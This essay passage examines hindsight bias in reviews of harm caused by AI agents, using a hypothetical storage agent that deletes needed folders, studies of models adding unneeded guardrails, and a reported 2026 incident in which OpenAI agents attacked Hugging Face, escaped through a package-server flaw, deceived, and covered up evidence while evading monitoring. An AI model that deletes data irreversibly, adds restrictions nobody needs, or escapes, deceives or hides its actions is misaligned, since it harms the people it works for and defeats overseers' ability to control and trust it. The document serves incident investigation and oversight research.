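A reviewer who reads only the log of that deletion will probably notice the name, and may write a rule that the agent must never delete a folder with "cust" in its name. A reviewer who examines all 2,000 deletions finds that 60 of the folders had "cust" in their names and that three of those mattered. That is one in twenty, the same rate as for all the deletions, so the name was no sign of danger. Requiring a backup before every deletion would be a better rule.

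The rule about names would have blocked 57 harmless deletions and prevented one of the four losses. The backup rule would have prevented all four, but would have used some storage. Either rule would have saved the customer records, so a reviewer who reads only the log from that night may well think of backups too, but has no evidence for preferring them.

The other 96 folders were near misses, 24 for every loss. The company could have learned from any one of them that its agent was destroying data it needed, but nobody had a reason to open those logs.

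Some lessons need only one incident. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article on how software companies review their failures, describes a security engineer who switched off some options in a software library used across a company. Days later, another team released an update and caused an outage. The review found that the security team had no data on which versions of the library were in use. One outage was enough to show this, because the data was missing however often outages happened. A single log misleads about lessons that depend on how often something happens, such as whether "cust" folders are riskier than others.

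### Why do people learn so little from near misses?

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees, and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

In a second set of studies, people with information about near misses chose riskier options than people without it. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss reduces the risk people feel without necessarily changing the risk they would calculate.

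A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, so some of this confidence could be reasonable, but a single safe outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of disaster on each launch is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, so her overall estimate is 5.5%. After one safe launch, Bayes' rule lowers it only to about 5.3%. If she also learns that the launch was safe only by luck, she should probably raise her estimate.

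Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied the same problem using situations such as a hurricane and a storm threatening an oil rig. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their conclusion that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur "illegitimately underestimate the danger" the next time. The study also found that some near misses lead people to act.

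People can take more risk after good luck, even when the outcomes are plainly random. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of coin tosses, then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take a certain 25 cents or bet on getting at least one right for 50 cents, with the prize doubling for each additional correct guess, up to $8 for all five. The best bet is always at least three, which pays $1 on average regardless of past guesses. Across three experiments, people who had guessed well took riskier bets.

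Airlines study near misses systematically, so commercial aviation should be a favourable case for learning from them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether US airlines can keep improving now that accidents are rare. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines made safety changes after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major risk.

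Peter Madsen told the newspaper that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that the ones they consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks". Some airlines may have been right to ignore these, since many such events really are minor. The newspaper did not report how many of the ignored events later led to accidents.

Managers may be able to help people recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that people at NASA recognised more of them when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders emphasised the project's importance. This is a correlation within one agency, and leaders who care about safety may also run their projects differently.

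None of this research involved AI agents, but their near misses are probably even easier to overlook. When the storage agent deletes a needed folder that happens to have a copy elsewhere, its log ends like the log of any successful clean-up. A person who had deleted the folder might at least remember feeling unsure.

### What do hospitals change after harm?

After serious harm, most American hospitals carry out a root-cause analysis, a structured review meant to find what contributed to the event and prevent it from happening again. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, read 302 of these reviews, conducted at one large teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The review teams proposed changes in 106 of them. The most common proposals were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%). These percentages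 are approximate at best, because the abstract gives a total of 731 proposals and the main text gives 499.

In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The review team concluded that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", attributed the event to human error, and proposed reviewing the policy at a staff meeting. In another case, a patient received a scan meant for someone with the same surname, and the hospital responded by reminding staff how to identify patients.

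Safety engineers consider reminders to follow policy a weak remedy. They prefer to remove the hazard or, if they can't, to install a physical guard, and they treat warnings as a last resort. A nurse who loses count during a long operation usually knows the policy, and hearing it again won't prevent the mistake.

Reminders probably appeal to reviewers because they already know what went wrong. Once someone has found the sponge, it is obvious that a correct count would have revealed it, and easy to respond by telling staff to count correctly. Investigators of the Cali crash could just as easily say that the pilots should have checked the computer entry. This explanation is an inference, since Kellogg and colleagues classified the proposals but did not study why the teams made them.

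The hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although it reviewed every case. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the changes that reviewers proposed. They may be right, but surgeons performed about 35,000 operations a year, and some errors would have happened under any policy. Nobody knows how many errors would have happened without the reviews, and Kellogg and colleagues note that no trial has tested whether root-cause analysis works.

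Hospitals also fail to make many of the changes they plan. A study of US veterans' hospitals, cited in a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, found that they never made 30% of planned changes and only partly made another 25%. They were more likely to make the stronger changes. Some harm may therefore recur after a review because nobody followed a good recommendation.

The opposite mistake is to credit a rule with preventing harm because the harm has not recurred. In the storage example, four deletions in 2,000 destroyed the only copy of something the company needed, so each deletion carried a risk of about 0.2%. The chance of deleting 60 "cust" folders without any loss is 0.998⁶⁰, or 89%. If the company banned these deletions and then had a year without losing customer records, it probably would have had one without the ban.

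Software companies also tend to treat a list of fixes as the goal of a review. In a survey cited in *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, 91% of respondents said the core purpose of their post-incident meetings was to record fixes. The article describes a typical meeting where somebody asks what the team is doing to make "100%" sure that the incident never happens again. If a sound decision ended badly by chance, the best answer may be that nothing should change, but that would be awkward to say at such a meeting.

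### When AI agents write the lessons

Some AI agents write short lessons after each run and read them before later ones. One such system, ReasoningBank, uses different instructions for writing lessons after successes and after failures. After a failed run, the model is told to consider the reasons for the failure and suggest ways to prevent it. Like the question at the software meeting, this instruction presupposes that something should change.

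*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what models learn from a failure that was only bad luck. Each of its 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, could be done with either of two tools. A log gave each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which would not justify switching to the worse tool, with its 60% success rate.

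For the main test, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent chose the better tool and hit a temporary error. A model read this run and wrote a lesson under ReasoningBank's failure instruction. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. Other sessions received an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, or a lesson the model had written from a version of the run in which the tool worked. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models.

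The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the failure, and 0.4% of the time when given the irrelevant note or the lesson from a success. Every session had the same log, and the lesson added no information about the tools beyond what was in the log and the previous result.

For example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that recommended trying the other backup tool immediately if the first one failed. This is good advice within a single run, since the second tool might still work. But the next session followed it when choosing which tool to use first, and so started with the worse one. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 described one failure in its lesson as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

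Only some switches to the worse tool were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and the lesson raised the share of worse choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, where the log had no such note, the lesson raised the share by about 18 points. Without that information, it is reasonable to suspect that a tool that has just failed is still broken, so only the smaller effect is clearly an error.

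Nakayashiki found the effect in six of the 11 models. Of the other five, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the chance failure, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so about 5% and 3% of the time.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work in the previous run, models chose it again 0.4% of the time if given the lesson from that success and 0.3% if given the irrelevant note. In research on near misses, by contrast, good luck made people bolder. A likely reason for the difference is that the models could see the worse tool's long record of failures, while people who have just escaped a disaster rarely have such a record. Nakayashiki did not test models without the log, so the result may not apply to agents that have only their lessons.

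### Can better instructions prevent these lessons?

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. The first added a note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given only what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was unsound. The note also explained that a single outcome does not by itself show whether a decision was right. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

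These are the shares of answers that chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, for all 11 models together and for the six that showed the effect:

| Model | Original instruction | Same instruction for both outcomes | With note on judging the decision | Irrelevant note instead of a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
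| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Both changes helped on average, but neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The note on judging the decision removed the effect in Gemini 3.8 Flash and made little difference to Kimi K3, so a company would have to test it on the model it uses. Using one instruction for both outcomes worked better overall, but it combined neutral wording with permission to change nothing, and the experiment can't show which mattered more.

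All the failures in the experiment were chance errors. If a tool had really broken, a model that had been told not to infer much from one outcome might have kept using it. Nakayashiki did not test this, so the downside of the improvement is unknown.

The study is also limited because the tasks were artificial and the models named a tool without running it. In each session, the model read a single lesson, whereas a working agent may have collected hundreds, some of which could correct the others or repeat the same mistake. Nakayashiki was the only author and used AI assistants for most of the work, including the design and the first draft. Nobody has replicated the results yet.

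### Fixing failures that never happened

Some systems have a model change the software around an agent, for example by adding a guardrail (a check that blocks certain actions). They keep the changes that make failures disappear. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a model does when there are no failures to fix.

One experiment gave five models records of a simple board game and a short menu of possible guardrails, including one that blocked violations of a "special rule". The game had no such violations unless the researchers inserted one. When they did, all five models added the guardrail in every one of their 60 runs. When every move was legal and the records had no noticeable pattern, the models added it in none of 60 runs.

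The researchers then used records in which every move was still legal, but the same square happened to come up repeatedly in some games. The models added the guardrail in 15 of 60 runs, citing the repeated moves as probable violations even though the records marked each one as legal.

The models made this mistake only when the pattern resembled a rule from a familiar game, such as the chess rule about repeated positions. Other coincidences, such as moves that shared a column, led to no guardrails in 180 runs. The wording of the prompt also mattered. The researchers had originally told the model that it was looking at "failing games". When they replaced this with neutral wording, or added a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete, the number of guardrails fell from 15 to 0.

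A reviewer who is given a log and asked "what went wrong here?" is in a similar position to a model that has been told the games are failing. The comparison is only suggestive, because after real harm something usually has gone wrong, even if nobody made a bad decision.

Once an unnecessary guardrail is in place, a system that counts only failures has no reason to remove it, since the failure it guards against never occurs with or without it. Wang and colleagues had models propose guardrails over four rounds, with no way of removing any, and compared three rules for accepting them:

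| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with the unnecessary guardrail after four rounds |
|---|---|
| The score does not get worse | 11 of 60 |
| The score improves | 2 of 60 |
| The model cites a real failure that the change prevents | 0 of 60 |

The prompt in these rounds did not describe the games as failing, so being given the job of adding guardrails was apparently enough to make some models add one. The second rule let in the unnecessary guardrail because it was batched with useful ones that raised the score of the whole batch. The third rule kept it out and still let in the guardrails for real failures in every run. That rule relied on a program that could tell with certainty whether a cited failure had happened, which is much easier in a board game than in a company's file storage.

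The evidence comes from one simple game, and one model, GLM-5.1, made 11 of the 15 original mistakes. The unnecessary guardrail also did no harm in the game, because it blocked no legal moves. But a ban on deleting "cust" folders would block 57 harmless deletions a year, and a company that counted only lost records would have no reason to lift it.

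## What makes reviews after harm fairer and more accurate?

The simplest remedy is to warn reviewers about hindsight, but warnings have a poor record. In the drawbridge trial, the reminder that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" barely changed the verdicts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites other research in which people failed to set aside something they knew, even with explicit instructions or incentives to do so.

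According to Fischhoff, people do not notice how knowing the outcome changes the weight they give to earlier facts, so they still do not know what to correct after being warned about hindsight bias.

### Listing reasons for other endings

Asking reviewers to explain other possible outcomes can reduce hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) described scientific experiments that could have come out in two ways and told some readers the result. Those readers' hindsight bias shrank, though it did not disappear, when they had to say how they would have explained the opposite result. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses, and told some of them which was correct. Fewer of the neuropsychologists showed hindsight bias if they first wrote down a reason why each diagnosis might have been right.

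A reviewer of the deleted folder could do the same in a few minutes. She might write that somebody had labelled it "unused", that nobody had opened it for fourteen months, and that "old" suggests a leftover copy.

A reviewer who lists ways a case could have ended differently should probably stop after two or three. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had people read about the Gurkha war and list ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten thought the real outcome was more inevitable than those who had to list two. Ten are hard to come up with, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that no other ending was likely.

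These experiments measured hindsight bias, and listing reasons may do little about outcome bias.

### Hiding the ending, then revealing it

Reviewers can't be influenced by an outcome they never learn. But someone has to remove it from the file, and that person usually knows it. Zhu and colleagues found that medical summaries written by someone who knows the diagnosis can give it away without naming it. Hiding the outcome also discards evidence, because harm can be a reason to suspect a bad decision when the record is incomplete.

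Forensic scientists have a procedure that avoids this loss. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues showed why it was needed. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was a pair the FBI had famously matched by mistake. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept to the original verdict.

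Dror and others proposed a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise her notes afterwards, within limits, but the first version stays on file.

A log reviewer could work the same way. She reads the log up to the deletion, writes down how likely it was that somebody still needed the folder, and rates the decision. Then she learns about the lost records. If she changes her rating, she has to explain what the loss showed about the decision. "The loss shows that the agent's search for copies did not work" would be a good reason, but "it turned out to be the customer records" would not.

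The fingerprint experiment shows that examiners need protection from outside information, but it did not test whether working in stages protects them. Working in stages also requires a colleague who knows the outcome and keeps it from the reviewer, which may be impossible in a small company where everyone spent the weekend looking for the lost records.

### Dekker's steps for seeing events from the inside

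Hiding the outcome helps a reviewer judge a decision, but to explain the decision she has to work out how the situation looked at the time. Dekker, who criticized the Cali report's investigators for not doing this, proposes five steps for doing so. The table applies them to the night the storage agent deleted 300 folders.

| Step | What the reviewer does with the log |
|---|---|
| 1. Lay out the events in the language of the work | Writes "storage system returns 'unused'; agent deletes folder", with times, and avoids labels such as "failed to verify" |
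| 2. Divide them into episodes | Separates the supervisor's request, the search for folders and the deletions, and explains why she starts with the request |
| 3. Find out what the world looked like in each episode | Lists what the tools had returned by then, and whether any tool could have shown that a copy existed |
| 4. Identify goals, knowledge and focus of attention | Notes the order to free space, the policy that allowed deletion, and that the reasoning mentions the label but not the name |
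| 5. Describe what happened in general terms | Writes "relied on a label as it had for earlier folders", with a link to each entry that supports this |

The order matters because investigators tend to start with the fifth step. An investigator who starts with "complacency" can find entries that fit it, and nobody else can check how she reached that conclusion. Dekker wants each general term to be traceable to particular events, so that others can verify or dispute it. He accepts that any reconstruction remains "a fictional story", open to revision when new evidence appears.

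He also quotes David Woods's test that a good account should resolve every anomaly in the record. If the agent had opened three other folders with "cust" in their names before deleting them, but had not opened "cust_old_2", reliance on the label would not explain the difference, and the reviewer would have to keep looking.

The steps still let in some hindsight. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker defines an event as any point where people did something or, with the investigator's hindsight, could have done something to change the course of events. He also advises investigators to use the outcome to choose which measurements to follow, for example airspeed if there was a stall warning. A reviewer who follows this advice will put the deletion of "cust_old_2" on her timeline and leave out the other 299. She could avoid this by asking a colleague who does not know the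 outcome to carry out the first three steps.

Dekker supports the steps with examples and does not report a trial in which investigators who used them did better. The steps also take time, and he warns that the fourth takes the most. That step is partly easier when reviewing an AI agent, because the log contains everything the agent received, but the log does not show which inputs affected the decision.

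### Prefix review in practice

A log can be cut at any point, which makes prefix review easier than hiding the ending of a hospital case. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, uses prefix review for every step of an agent's run. The judge receives the information the agent had at that step, including its available tools, and what the agent then produced. It does not receive later events or its own verdicts on other steps. It then writes a short criticism and decides whether the step contains an error.

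Prefix review makes judgments about causes less accurate, as when Liu and colleagues' judges gave useful actions lower scores. A reviewer needs the whole log to establish what the deletion caused. If the same person also judges foreseeability, she should do that first, from the prefix.

Reviewers also need to be asked about each step. When Mohammadi showed a model every step but asked only about the final reply, the model flagged runs with hidden faults at a rate 69 percentage points higher than correct runs. When the model checked each step, the difference was 100 points.

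Reviewing every prefix of a log takes a lot of reading. If a log has 300 steps of equal length, a judge that rereads the log up to and including each step reads 45,150 steps in total, about 150 times as many as a judge that reads the log once. Software can store and reuse some of this work, but a human reviewer cannot. She will want to see only the important prefix, and then she can guess why the log stops there.

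### Rating harmful and uneventful logs together

One way to reduce these biases is to mix the harmful log with others. A company could take the log of the "cust_old_2" deletion and 19 logs of deletions that caused no trouble, cut each off just before the deletion, and have someone who doesn't know which deletion caused harm rate all 20. If the harmful log looks no different from the rest, it has a one in 20 chance of receiving the worst rating. If it does receive the worst rating, that is some evidence that a careful reader could have seen a problem beforehand.

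Adding incidents would strengthen this evidence more than adding reviewers. Ten reviewers of the same incident may all dislike an untidy folder name that has nothing to do with the danger, but an untidy name is unlikely to turn up in every incident by chance.

Blind rating can also find near misses. In some of the 19 uneventful logs, an agent may have deleted a folder that the company needed but happened to have a copy of. A reviewer who does not know that no harm followed has no reason to pass over these logs.

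Comparing the 20 logs with one another misses any fault they all share. The storage agent never made a backup before deleting anything, so that failure doesn't distinguish one log from the rest. Besides ranking the logs, the reviewer needs to judge each one against a standard, such as whether the agent checked for a copy before doing something it could not undo.

The company also has to keep ordinary logs and pay somebody to read 20 logs instead of one. Reviewers may recognise a famous incident anyway. None of the studies described here has tried this procedure on agents' logs. It routinely applies the design of experiments such as Caplan and colleagues', so there is good reason to expect it to reduce both biases, but nobody has measured by how much.

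### Can an AI reviewer ignore what it knows?

An AI reviewer has one advantage over a human reviewer, because a company can start a fresh copy that has not seen the outcome. Christian and Mazor tested whether using a copy that lacks certain information works better than telling a model to ignore it. They gave two older models 65 scenarios that each required a yes or no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and did not study outcomes.

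They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the scenario mentioned neither, and measured the difference in logits, the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". A shift of 1.34 logits would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 79%.

| What the model received | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario with race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
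| Also told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Also told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Also told to estimate its answer if it had not known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, after it had seen the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from the answers they gave when they really did not know. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but partly by overcorrecting individual answers. Jhang found milder overcorrection with outcomes, where models told to set an ending aside gave it lower estimates than they had given without knowing it.

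Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. If the question left out race and gender, the copy's answer could not depend on them, and the models mostly deferred to that answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what they would have said without them, the models used this tool only 8% to 35% of the time. Even after the instruction to ignore, GPT-4.1 kept gendered pronouns in a third of its calls and Qwen in more than three-quarters, which revealed gender to the copy.

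For log review, this suggests that a company's software, rather than a model that knows the ending, should cut the log and start the fresh copy. This is an inference from tests of race, gender and flattery towards users, none of which had a model review an accident.

The company could also measure directly how much the ending affects a review. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a tool that prepares two versions of a prompt, one with names replaced by codes, and compares the model's answers. The tool is meant to stop a model from relying on what it learned about those names in training. The same comparison would work with two copies of a log, one with the ending and one without.

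Deciding what to hide is harder than hiding it. The tool's developers let users choose whether to hide disease names, because the names carry prior beliefs but are also part of the problem being assessed. The folder name "cust_old_2" presents a similar difficulty. A reviewer who has heard about the loss may recognise it, but replacing it with a code would remove the best evidence that the folder was important.

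### Recording the risk before acting

Fresh copies cannot help a human reviewer who already knows the outcome, but she would have less to reconstruct if someone had written down the risk beforehand. For example, a company could require its agent to record, before each deletion, how likely it is that someone still needs the folder, whether the agent has found another copy of the folder, and why it is deleting it.

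A single loss can't show that a 5% estimate was wrong, but the outcomes of 2,000 such estimates can. If an agent estimates a 5% chance that the company will need each of 2,000 folders, and a later audit finds that the company needed 100 of them, the estimates were right on average. If the company needed 300, the agent underestimated the risk, even if every one of those folders had a copy and nobody noticed any harm.

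The estimate prevents most hindsight bias but, like the stated 8% risk in the bypass case, still allows outcome bias. Recording it could even increase the blame, because a critic can write that the agent knew about the risk and went ahead. Supervisors who expect this may prefer low estimates, and an agent that receives lower scores in training for recording high risks could learn to prefer them too.

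An AI model's estimate may also be poor, and more elaborate questions do not necessarily improve it. In one of Jhang's experiments, models gave several estimates for each problem. Asking them to weight each estimate by how likely it was increased their average error by 2.75 percentage points on one kind of problem and 2.05 on another. A single estimate with a reason is probably enough. To limit the extra work, the company could require it only for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion.

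### Running the agent again

A log records only one run, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the agent would usually have done the same thing. If the company saved the agent's state at some point (its instructions, the text in its context, its files and its tools), it can restart the agent from there many times and count how often the agent does the same thing.

Suppose that 3 of 100 re-runs end in the loss of the records. The estimated risk is 3%, but 100 runs are not many. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of risks that fit the result:

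(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, 0.03, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 1% to 8%. If none of the 100 runs had ended in harm, it would still reach almost 4%, so re-runs without harm do not prove that an accident was a fluke. A harm with a true risk of 0.2% per run has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 re-runs.

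The count measures how often this agent takes this action from this state, but not how likely the folder was to matter, because the folder holds the customer records in every re-run. To estimate that likelihood, the company needs something like its audit of similar folders.

The answer also depends on where the runs start. The agent might delete the folder in 3 of 100 runs that start at the beginning of the night, and in 95 of 100 that start just after it has written that the policy allows deletion. The first figure measures how risky it was to set the agent going. If the risk were the same each night, running the agent every night for a month would carry about a 60% chance of at least one loss. The company could have found this out beforehand by testing the agent on a copy of its storage, so a reviewer may fairly ask why it didn't.

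Re-runs can also test explanations. The reviewer can rename the folder "customer_records", or remove the order to free space, and see whether the agent still deletes it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this work "model forensics". It argues that a harmful action alone cannot show that a model has bad aims, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations. Those findings come from past research, often on weaker models, and may not hold for future ones.

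Re-runs can mislead if the model has changed, and they may be impossible if it is gone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to the main model involved, so METR could not query it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, points out that this model was responsible for 95% of the activity. OpenAI may have had good security reasons, but its decision ruled out the most direct test of how likely the attack had been. The European Union's AI Act addresses a related problem. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

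The surroundings change too. The July attack depended on messages from hundreds of other agents and on a flaw in a package server. If engineers have repaired the server, the agents can't escape through it, and the re-runs will look safe. Investigators usually have to build an imitation of the old surroundings to avoid causing a second real attack.

An agent may then notice something artificial, such as a wrong date or a website that never changes, and behave better than it did the first time. So a re-run in which the harm recurs is stronger evidence than one in which it does not.

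### Investigating without blame

Some remedies need an institution, because the people who hold the evidence may not want anyone to see it. Aviation has the best-known model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The only purpose of an investigation under these rules is to prevent accidents, and it must not assign blame or liability. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may send representatives.

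Reviews after harm should leave blame to separate proceedings. In aviation, Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation, and American law keeps federal investigators' reports on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. A pilot who admits a mistake to investigators therefore has less to fear than one who admits it in court.

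A review that excludes blame can still be biased by hindsight. Annex 13 applied to the Cali crash, but Dekker found that the investigators had looked for missed opportunities, a practice he objects to. An investigator who doesn't want to punish anyone can still overestimate how visible a danger was, and so recommend a useless rule.

Unlike accident investigators, courts can order a company to compensate the people it harmed, and they let each side challenge the other's evidence. A good defence lawyer will explain how things could reasonably have gone another way, as Slovic and Fischhoff asked their readers to do. But a negligence case depends on the judgement that hindsight distorts, and a company that expects a lawsuit has a motive to volunteer as little information as possible.

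A society can use both, as aviation does. The distinction would have been useful in the OpenAI case. The on-call staff who let a test continue on 27 June must have had reasons, but OpenAI did not publish them. The staff might explain their decision to an investigator who could not use the explanation against them.

### Who should investigate AI incidents?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against human intentions and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had documented 44 incidents at four companies in May.

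The investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. They would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and permission to run the models and try to reproduce what happened. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter early investigations to establish basic facts.

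The review that METR and Redwood carried out in August fell well short of this.

| | Air-accident investigation | Lawsuit | The August review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent the next accident | Decide who is liable | Understand the agents' behaviour |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Yes, through the court | No |
| Limits on its scope | Set by the investigators | Set by the claims | Agreed with OpenAI |

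The investigators spent their six days mostly on the events of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies, according to the opening of the report as reposted by beSpacific (2026).

In a September letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms. Commenters on LessWrong objected that OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

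Limited time also made the review depend on AI analysts, which by METR's estimate used about $400,000 worth of processing at OpenAI's expense. The investigators asked a second analyst to check the account that had obscured an attacker's deception, and it replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the action. A similar model may repeat the first one's mistake, so an independent investigator would also need the freedom to choose other models.

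Critics of these arrangements want a public body with legal powers. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared the case to an air crash in which the manufacturer limits the investigation. Common Dreams reported two experts' argument that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. The experts proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the information investigators would need and provide it on request.

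A public body could also settle disputes over confidential logs. Representative Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. Publishing them in full could expose stolen passwords and working attack methods, but an investigator with legal powers could read them in private and publish the findings.

An independent investigative body would have drawbacks. Security staff would spend time on its requests, and companies might keep fewer records if they expected outsiders to read them. The government would also have to hire people who understand these systems, most of whom work for the companies under investigation or for groups that need those companies' cooperation. Hindsight could still bias the investigators, because they would open a file knowing that something had gone wrong.

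American law has moved towards reporting more than investigation. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. An audit checks precautions in advance but does not establish why a particular incident happened. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluations.

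By September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of a federal AI safety law before the November election as possibly remote. Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, with answers due by 1 October.

Voluntary access has continued. METR's *Updates* record its president's Senate testimony on 30 September and, in October, a three-week test in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. That month METR also argued that companies should protect their logging and monitoring tools as critical to security, because AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of what they did. Even an investigator with full legal powers would depend on that protection, since she could only compel a company to hand over the logs that its agents had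 left intact.
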